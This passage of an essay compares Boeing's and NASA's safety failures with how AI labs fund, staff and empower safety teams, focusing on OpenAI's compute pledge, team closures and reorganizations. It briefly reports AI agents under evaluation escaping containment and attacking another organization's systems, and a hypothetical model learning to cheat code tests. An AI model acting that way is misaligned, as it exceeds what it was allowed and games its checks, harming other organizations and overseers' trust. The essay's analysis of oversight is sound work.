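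When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized that 97% of employees understood how to report pressure. This was a poor answer, because knowing the procedure doesn't help people who are afraid to use it.

Some representatives did raise concerns inside Boeing. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness. Others knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It concedes that some of the representatives' failures to pass on information did not break the FAA's rules.

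Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, had no formal safety role. In June 2018 he asked the head of the 737 program to stop the production line because workers were exhausted and skipping established steps. He waited more than five weeks for a meeting. Pierson told him that the military would stop in such conditions, and says the reply was, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early. There is no evidence that the problems he reported contributed to the crashes.

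It is harder to show that the change of goals caused all this. Many of the employees who describe a decline since the merger contacted the committee themselves, and a single survey can't show whether pressure had grown. Competition is another plausible cause. Boeing had been leaning toward designing a new airplane until 2011, when American Airlines warned that it was about to buy hundreds of jets from Airbus. Updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for a new design. A company run by engineers might also have chosen the update.

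After the crashes, Boeing decided in 2019 that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. In 2021 it separated the office that runs the authorized representatives from both the design engineers and the business units, and in 2022 it gave the representatives an ombudsperson.

An expert panel then spent a year checking how well this had worked, interviewing more than 250 people and reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, released in February 2024, says that the new structure reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that determine whom Boeing furloughs first. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees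 on safety culture. It saw attention to the speaking part of Boeing's slogan, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but little or none to seeking or listening.

Boeing said it had taken important steps but had more work to do, according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

The panel's finding about pay is useful for judging a lab. If the head of a product team helps decide an evaluator's raise, the evaluator may be less independent than they appear on the organization chart.

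### The shuttle program before Columbia

NASA's shuttle program had a similar problem for nearly the opposite reason, since the agency had too many goals. Insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and on February 1, 2003, the shuttle broke apart, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

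When the Cold War ended, NASA lost its best argument for more money but kept most of its ambitions. It tried to fund them by becoming more efficient, under the slogan "Faster, better, cheaper". Much of the money came from the shuttle program, whose budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. From 1994, the White House budget office required NASA to cover any overspending on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

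NASA also cut the shuttle's workforce, and it cut its own employees faster than its contractors'.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at Kennedy Space Center | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

These figures cover everyone on the program, not only safety staff, but the people in the last three rows did much of the checking. At Kennedy, a team of NASA engineers and a team of contractors had traditionally checked each other's work before a launch. José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton in 1995 that cutting these checks to save money was the biggest threat to crews since the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger.

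Other experts disagreed with him. A committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, reported in 1995 that the shuttle was "a mature and reliable system" and that NASA could cut its safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". NASA's own safety advisory panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

NASA sided with Kraft and in 1996 signed a contract that handed much of the shuttle's operation, including some safety inspections, to a private company, United Space Alliance. The company had to meet a series of safety conditions before earning any performance fee, and it kept 35% of any savings. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this kind of arrangement can draw effort away from safety, because savings are much easier to measure. NASA had at least noticed the problem, since it included the safety conditions.

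NASA's safety staff was too small, and it also lacked authority. After Challenger, a presidential commission had recommended a safety office at headquarters with "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA. The agency created the office but didn't give it that authority. Each spaceflight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. In 1996 NASA also moved management of the shuttle from headquarters back to one of the centers, where it had been before Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, called this "a safety issue" and resigned.

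NASA described itself differently, telling the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a later chapter by the board, says that this "did not reflect reality" and that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. This gap between what NASA said and what it did is an example of decoupling, and no researcher could have discovered it by reading NASA's statements about safety.

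The board can't prove that a larger or more powerful safety staff would have saved Columbia. An outside review in 1994 judged that the first round of cuts had come mostly from efficiencies. By early 2000, though, NASA's leaders had themselves decided that the reductions had gone too far, and they began to hire again. (NASA set up independent safety bodies after the accident.)

Columbia also gives some support to the view that focus helps safety work. A government committee had warned in 1990 that NASA was "trying to do too much". *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of causes, which includes "fluctuating priorities" and the lack of an agreed national vision for human spaceflight. If NASA had given up the station, it might have had the money to maintain the shuttle properly. But it could also have kept the shuttle short of money to reach Mars,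 the real goal of its administrator, Daniel Goldin.

### Normalization of deviance

Foam had hit shuttles on earlier missions without causing a disaster. According to The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault*, managers had come to regard the strikes as an acceptable abnormality that posed no safety risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had named this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on Challenger. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they treat the violation as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest, and Vaughan thought the managers who launched Challenger sincerely believed it was safe.

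A long run of successes can hide a serious risk. The shuttle flew 87 missions safely between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia. If each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights was 0.99 to the 87th power, or about 42%. At a 2% risk, it was about 17%. Managers took reassurance from a record that could easily have occurred even if the shuttle was far too dangerous.

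*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI labs are prone to the same process. It draws on Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and identifies four mechanisms.

- Production pressure makes safety work look like friction, until the people who want to wait have to prove that a launch is unsafe.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety.
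- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because large organizations divide up work and pass information through layers of managers.
- Independent oversight erodes as overseers come to trust and cooperate with the companies they oversee.

None of these requires a change in the mission, so if Barkett and colleagues are right, a lab's safety work could weaken however its mission is worded.

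The comparison is strongest on oversight. Labs write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether the results allow a release. Boeing's authorized representatives had a legal duty to the FAA, though the arrangement worked badly, while most lab evaluators have no comparable duty to anyone outside the lab.

The comparison is weaker on production pressure. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof at AI labs has shifted just as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. They are largely theoretical, about how an AI race might go, and can't show who bears the burden of proof when a lab decides on a release today. Showing that would take testimony or documents from inside the labs.

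False assurance could be a bigger or smaller problem at an AI lab than at NASA. The shuttle was the same basic vehicle on every flight, but each new AI model can do things that its predecessor couldn't, so a safe record carries over less well. But millions of people use a chatbot every day, so common faults are found much sooner than they would be in a few launches a year. Rare catastrophes are the main problem for both.

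Labs also get warnings that fall short of catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another organization's working systems. Like a foam strike, such an incident can lead people to fix the problem or to conclude that they can live with it. The incident alone doesn't establish that normalization is happening.

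Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can't show how often the same pressures end harmlessly, because they chose cases with unusually full records, and investigators compile such records after disasters. They note that AI labs employ large safety teams and discuss these risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. They accept that the evidence so far, such as safety researchers' resignations and revised safety policies, also fits labs that are learning under difficult conditions.

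What prompts a lab to revise its safety policies may show whether it is learning or normalizing deviance. A lab that is learning is likely to revise them when it gets new safety information, and may well tighten them, whereas a lab that is normalizing deviance is likely to loosen them when a competitor releases something. Labs publish many of their revisions with dates, so the timing can be checked, although new safety information and a competitor's release could easily come in the same month, making it hard to tell which one prompted a revision.

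### Which cases resemble an AI lab

A lab that announces a scope rule looks most like Coinbase. In both cases, a chief executive tells highly paid employees what the company is for, and those who disagree can find another job fairly easily. An announcement also has a date, so outsiders can compare hiring and departures before and after it. That comparison is harder for Boeing because nobody can say exactly when it began to value its engineers less.

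Coinbase excluded activism, which had little to do with whether its exchange worked. Its experience is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens to an AI lab's policy and societal researchers, whose departure wouldn't make next month's model any worse. It is a poor guide to what happens to evaluation and product safety staff, because they judge the product itself.

Evaluators' position is much more like that of Boeing's authorized representatives or NASA's safety staff. Their employer wants to launch, and their findings can delay it. Managers at both organizations could weaken the safety role without abolishing it, by shortening the tests, setting the reviewers' pay or leaving them without the authority to stop anything. A scope rule that names safe AGI wouldn't prevent any of these, and evaluators might have no announcement to object to.

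Microfinance is the closest match for alignment research, which can also serve both the mission and the business. A lab that moves its alignment researchers from studying hidden goals to making a coding agent follow instructions is still doing alignment research, just as a microfinance lender that moves to larger loans is still lending. The lab's headcount and budget for alignment could both rise while no one is left working on the least profitable questions.

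## Checking money, computing power and staff

A lab's managers know which teams use its chips and who works on what. Outsiders have to piece this together from public promises, leaks, court testimony, securities filings and job ads, any of which can be misleading.

Someone with the standing to question a lab, such as a legislator or a senior job candidate, should ask for figures from before and after the change of wording:

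- how much computing power (compute, for short) each kind of safety work used per quarter, and the lab's total for the same quarter
- how many people worked full-time on each kind, counted the same way on both dates
- how many requests for compute or new staff each team made, and how many its managers refused
- for any team that closed, how many members kept their old work, how many changed work and how many left the company

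The refusals matter because a team may have a small budget simply because it never asked for more.

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage would be (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The "if not" was a mistake because it let OpenAI say yes without giving a number. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would keep the promise.

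### The 20% pledge

OpenAI had made that promise in July 2023, about three months before "AGI focus" appeared on its careers page. It was setting up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the team needed compute as well as money for salaries.

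The senators described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, but the 20% applied only to computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The timetable was also unclear. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

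OpenAI's compute pledge also did not clearly belong to one team. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. In August 2024, after the team had closed, Altman posted that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company". This stretches the original wording, because the 2023 announcement promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described safety work on current models like ChatGPT as additional to that.

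An example shows how much the choice of reading matters. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total then tripled every year. *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples annually. The total would be 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700. The table gives the share of each year's total that the pledge would require.

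| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of all compute, as the senators put it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute would expect 10 to 40 times as much as the wording required. The real shares probably shrink faster than in the example, because a dollar tends to buy more compute each year.

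The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise on the most generous reading of the timetable. In the example, it could deliver all 20 units in the final year using less than 1% of that year's compute, but that would be three years too late for the team.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

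Tech Brew puts the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. In the example above, a first-year share that low would fit only the timetable that left almost all the computing power to the end.

The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

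Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and soon had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean the shortage began before OpenAI adopted the "AGI focus" value.

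All these sources were anonymous. They said they feared losing their jobs or equity, which was reasonable because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. But the agreements would have discouraged people from speaking either way, so a lack of complaints from former staff before mid-2024 isn't very reassuring.

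### What the accounts don't separate

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish much more about their finances than private companies do. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its planned share sale, on October 26. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool". The company allocates this pool among research, model development, serving customers and internal use.

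Safety research isn't one of the four uses. It is presumably part of research or model development, where a reader can't separate it from work on making models more capable. Anthropic also says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so its managers could nearly always find another use for the compute they give a safety team.

A shared pool isn't a bad sign in itself, because managers can give evaluators chips within hours if they urgently need to test a model. But managers can also take the chips back that quickly, and a breakdown into four uses wouldn't show the change. OpenAI's quarterly budgets suggest that labs track compute by team, so a lab could probably publish a safety figure if it wanted to.

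Outside estimates don't separate out safety spending either. Epoch AI used press reports to divide Anthropic's 2025 expenses into $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff. Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading lab, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that share could include a great deal of safety research or hardly any.

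Gan's paper models a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. The 5% is a scenario assumption that Gan calibrates to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. People could easily misquote it as an estimate of the share that a real lab gives to safety research.

Even a lab that wanted to report honestly what share of its resources goes to safety would have trouble deciding what to include. As Gan notes, a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and real safety research can make models more capable. For example, work on making a model follow instructions more reliably is both safety and capability research. A lab could raise its reported safety share by classifying such projects as safety research, without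 changing anyone's work.

A falling share doesn't prove that a lab cut its safety budget, either. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, about 90 times the 2023 rate. If safety research had received a tenth of the total in 2023 and its budget had since grown tenfold, it would now receive about 1%. Safety researchers would have far more compute than before, but less relative to the people building the models they study.

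Salaries are small compared with spending on compute. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was advertising jobs for specialists in catastrophic harms at salaries in the mid- to upper $200,000s. If a lab paid 200 safety staff $275,000 each, it would spend $55 million a year before stock, or about half of what Anthropic spends on compute in a day. Most of the money for alignment research and evaluation therefore goes to compute. But staff numbers are a better measure for policy researchers, who need so little compute that their share would be tiny even at a lab that took their work seriously.

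A document's intended audience can also affect how committed to safety a lab appears. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing may understate the company's commitment. A blog post meant to recruit safety researchers is likely to overstate a lab's commitment.

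### Three teams that closed

Since 2024, OpenAI has closed three teams whose work was at least partly about safety. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, though news reports often treat it that way. The closure removes a manager, a shared budget and a name that other staff recognize. Researchers who are reassigned may continue their projects or have to drop them. When a researcher leaves the lab, the project probably ends too, unless the lab hires a replacement.

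| Team | Closed | Size | What happened to its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25, after both leaders had resigned | OpenAI reassigned them; some continued similar work, and others later left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not public | Its economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist; others joined different teams or left |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | 7 | All moved to other teams; its leader became chief futurist |

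OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organization. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in this but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Alignment researchers who sit with the people training the next model have a better chance of getting their methods into it. But because their new manager has a model to finish, they have a harder time pursuing questions that won't matter for several years.

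Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's resignation by thanking him and writing that "we need to keep elevating our safety work". Kahn read their plans as a shift toward testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. If so, the reassigned researchers may have been studying a different subject even though their job descriptions still included the word "safety".

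OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. When the team closed, some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, which was about a month old. OpenAI later closed Mission Alignment too, and Platformer reported that it had transferred all seven employees. A project from AGI Readiness could therefore have changed owners twice in about 16 months without OpenAI canceling it. The project's most recent paper or internal owner would be more useful for tracing it than the organization chart.

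Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, was still the company's chief futurist when he testified in court in May 2026. OpenAI had kept the person most closely associated with the team's subject, but someone who loses a team of seven can get less done, even with a new title.

### What witnesses said under oath

The court case was Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves.

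His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she testified on May 7 that she had seen OpenAI become less focused on research and more on commercial products. The team had been particularly concerned about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. When the team closed, OpenAI let its members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none where she could focus on the work she wanted, so she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did that kind of work.

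Her account shows how a reassignment can turn into a departure. In a company's records, she would look like an employee who turned down the chance of another job. But she couldn't find a job at OpenAI studying concentrations of power, and that is the important fact for someone trying to find out whether the company still did that work.

OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, like the amounts the company got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed that much compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The lawyers had a reasonable point, because the Superalignment team's main complaint was that it had too little compute, and selling products is one way to pay for more.

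The newspaper's summary of her testimony has one apparent error. It says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband Superalignment, but Kahn had reported that team's closure in May. His date is more reliable because his article came out within days of the event.

OpenAI's side called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon who has been on OpenAI's board since August 2024. He testified on May 12 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He added, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety."

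Campbell and Kolter could both be right. The teams in KTVU's report of his testimony work on guardrails, preparedness, rules for models and investigations, which mostly fall under product safety and dangerous-capability evaluation. Campbell was talking about policy and societal research. A company could hire dozens of people for the first two and still have nobody doing what she did. (Kolter's list also predates OpenAI's reorganization of its safety work in July 2026.)

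The verdict doesn't help to decide between them. On May 18 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The court didn't rule on whether OpenAI had neglected safety, so it is a mistake to cite the verdict as clearing its safety record. The testimony is still better evidence than an anonymous quote, because witnesses can be penalized for lying and questioned by the other side's lawyers. But each side chose witnesses who would help its case.

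### Counting safety staff

The best-known estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* lists eight researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

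This is one person's estimate, made four months after he left the company. He still had friends there who worked on AGI safety, and the departures Goldman names are real, so the estimate is probably close. He also said that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In Goldman's account, the spokesperson didn't dispute the numbers or offer others.

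Kokotajlo's 16 and Kolter's 200 count different groups, so they don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew more than tenfold in two years. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI, while Kolter included the teams that protect users of current products. Many of the jobs Kolter counted may have already been filled in 2024 by people Kokotajlo left out.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, called the leading labs' investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money for making models more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

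Mentat objects that the count doesn't define what it measures. This is a serious problem because a full-time count omits engineers who spend a day a week on safety, so it penalizes labs that make safety part of everyone's job. And if one lab calls its content moderators safety staff and another doesn't, the first will look more responsible for no good reason. The figure still roughly indicates that safety staff are a small minority, but it can't show whether a lab has changed, because that takes two counts by the same method.

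Even with two good counts, the result depends on which number is used. For example, a hypothetical lab triples in size over two years.

| Staff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 30 | 25 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 10 | 25 |
| Product safety | 15 | 68 |
| Policy and societal research | 5 | 2 |
| All safety work | 60 | 120 |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety work as a share of staff | 6% | 4% |

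The lab has doubled its safety staff, but safety's share has fallen by a third. Neither figure shows that the lab has lost more than half of its policy researchers, which is the loss one would expect from a rule like "AGI focus".

It makes more sense to compare each kind of safety work with whatever creates the need for it than with the total number of staff. If the lab in the example released two models a year before and ten a year after, it went from five evaluators per release to two and a half. If its users grew from 100 million to 800 million, the number of users per member of the product safety staff rose from 6.7 million to almost 12 million. Both teams are probably more overworked than before, even though they are much bigger.

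Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. An alignment team of 10 with a generous budget for agents might now get more done than a team of 30 did in 2024, and a team without such a budget could fall behind even if it kept all its people. Anyone asking a lab about safety staff should also ask how much the team can spend on agents.

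### Job ads and published research

Job ads can reveal a team that is shrinking without layoffs. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on November 25, 2026. An outsider can use it to look for when a team stopped advertising, and check whether that was before or after the lab changed its mission.

Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) analyzed job openings in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The paper doesn't report safety as a separate category, so someone would have to read and classify the listings to find safety's share.

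These percentages are limited evidence. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of its total, so it must have had roughly 700 openings. The 7% for research was therefore still about 50 jobs. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. One ad may lead to ten hires or to none.

Job titles can mislead as well. Anthropic told Axios that it names the exact harm in its titles and job descriptions to find the right experts. A search for words like "biological" or "explosives" will therefore find these jobs easily, but it will miss an alignment researcher whom another lab hires as a "research engineer". Comparing one lab's ads over time is safest, but even that fails if the lab changes how it writes them.

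Another approach is to count what labs publish. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* collects the titles and dates of research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, uses an AI model to classify each work as safety or not from its title, and estimates how the safety share changes over time. This method is easy to repeat and measures finished work instead of promises. But the data come from an index of papers for DeepMind and from blog posts for the other two. Companies choose which work to feature on their blogs, so the authors advise discounting the difference between DeepMind and the others.

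Published research also depends on what a lab allows its staff to publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, a lab's safety publications could fall even if its researchers do as much safety work as before. Outsiders would need to know how many papers researchers had submitted for approval to distinguish this from a real cut in safety work, and labs don't usually publish that number.

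## Checking authority and which safety topics still count

A lab can double its safety budget and still ignore what its safety teams find. NASA, for example, paid for a safety office at headquarters that had no authority over the spaceflight centers. A safety team's authority can also depend on its subject. Executives may listen carefully to the people who test models for bioweapons risks but never meet the people who study elections.

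### Five signs of status

Outsiders can look for five signs of a safety team's status, starting with the ones that are easier to find out about.

- Who does the team report to? If its head answers to the executive who has to finish the model, that executive can settle a disagreement without anyone higher up hearing about it.
- May it publish? Managers have more reason to act on a finding if they know that outsiders will read it.
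- Does it see models early? If a full set of tests takes three weeks and the team gets the model ten days before launch, it has to skip about half of them.
- Can it delay a release? A written power to do so is weak evidence. A case in which the team asked for two more weeks and got them is much better.
- Does its work earn promotion? If a lab promotes people for launches, a researcher who prevented a bad launch has nothing to put on the form.

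A safety team that never uses its veto looks the same from outside as a team without one. If a lab hasn't delayed a release in two years, its models may have been safe, or its evaluators may have objected and been overruled.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His job had included alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the change directly affected at least two of the four kinds of safety work. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, relaying a Wired report, Chen wanted safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" and to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about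 models, products and launches.

Chen has a point. Suppose researchers plan to reward a model for passing automated tests of its code, and a safety researcher suspects that this will teach it to cheat. If she attends the planning meetings, she can suggest a different reward before training begins. If she doesn't see the model until it is finished, she has to ask her colleagues to repeat months of expensive training, and they will probably resist.

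According to TNW, critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. How much this matters depends on how disagreements between safety and research are handled. If the two have separate bosses, a serious dispute is likely to reach Altman and leave emails behind. Glaese is responsible for both, so she can decide by herself, and there may be no dispute for anyone to find. She might side with safety more often than Altman would, but outsiders wouldn't know.

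Boeing's reforms after the 737 MAX crashes partly support both sides. Boeing put its engineers under a chief engineer, which was a bit like putting safety staff under research instead of product. But it also separated the people who check designs for the regulator from the design engineers. By that standard, Glaese should oversee OpenAI's alignment researchers but not its evaluators.

The head of safety has also changed often. Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024, and Saachi Jain took over from him, at first as interim head. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July too. It also reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, left that summer.

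The departures don't seem to have been a purge of safety people. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left at around the same time, and one of Axios's sources described the departures as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Even so, the turnover could have unintentionally weakened the safety teams for a while, because a new head of safety needs time to learn whom to trust and when to insist.

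### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

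The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree more about the word "disbanded" than about the facts. The Financial Times reported that responsibility for subjects like biological and cyber risk had gone to senior staff in existing teams, and OpenAI described much the same arrangement in its reply. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The change seems to have come after the move under Glaese, since Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness then.

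There is a reasonable case for splitting up such a team. As TNW points out, a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and its members may not know the models as well as the engineers do. Many security departments have moved their specialists closer to engineers for this reason.

The drawback is that each team may see only part of a risk. For example, a model might be fairly good at both hacking and biology without reaching the danger threshold in either. If it could break into a laboratory's computers and understand what it found there, it might be more dangerous than either result suggests. A team that covered both subjects would be more likely to notice this. With separate leaders, Jain has to notice it herself or make sure that they talk to each other.

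OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the work survived. In early August, the company slowed down its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking skills. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links test results to safeguards and releases. Astra was the first model to get that rating, which requires stronger safeguards. The framework is more than symbolic, because it still constrains the company's main product.

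It is less clear who had the authority. TNW notes that OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, and its models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That gave executives reason to be careful even without an evaluator telling them to. A decision to delay a release when there has been no recent scandal would be a better test of evaluators' authority.

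OpenAI has since proposed or started two other checks that could raise evaluators' status. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing a major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Such a rule would give evaluators a role long before launch. But OpenAI says it is still building toward full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence.

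Outside assessors provide the other check. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a program in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work on site, and the rules cover talking to employees and publishing results. If OpenAI lets them publish unwelcome findings, they could make up for some of the independence that its own evaluators may have lost in July.

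### What staff tell interviewers

By interviewing staff at technology companies, researchers have learned more about things an organization chart doesn't show, such as whether product managers respond to evaluators and whether safety work leads to promotion.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people in industry who deal with AI's fairness, transparency, privacy or safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Many describe severely understaffed teams. The roles most often missing are in design, user research and policy, and people who hold them often have little job security.

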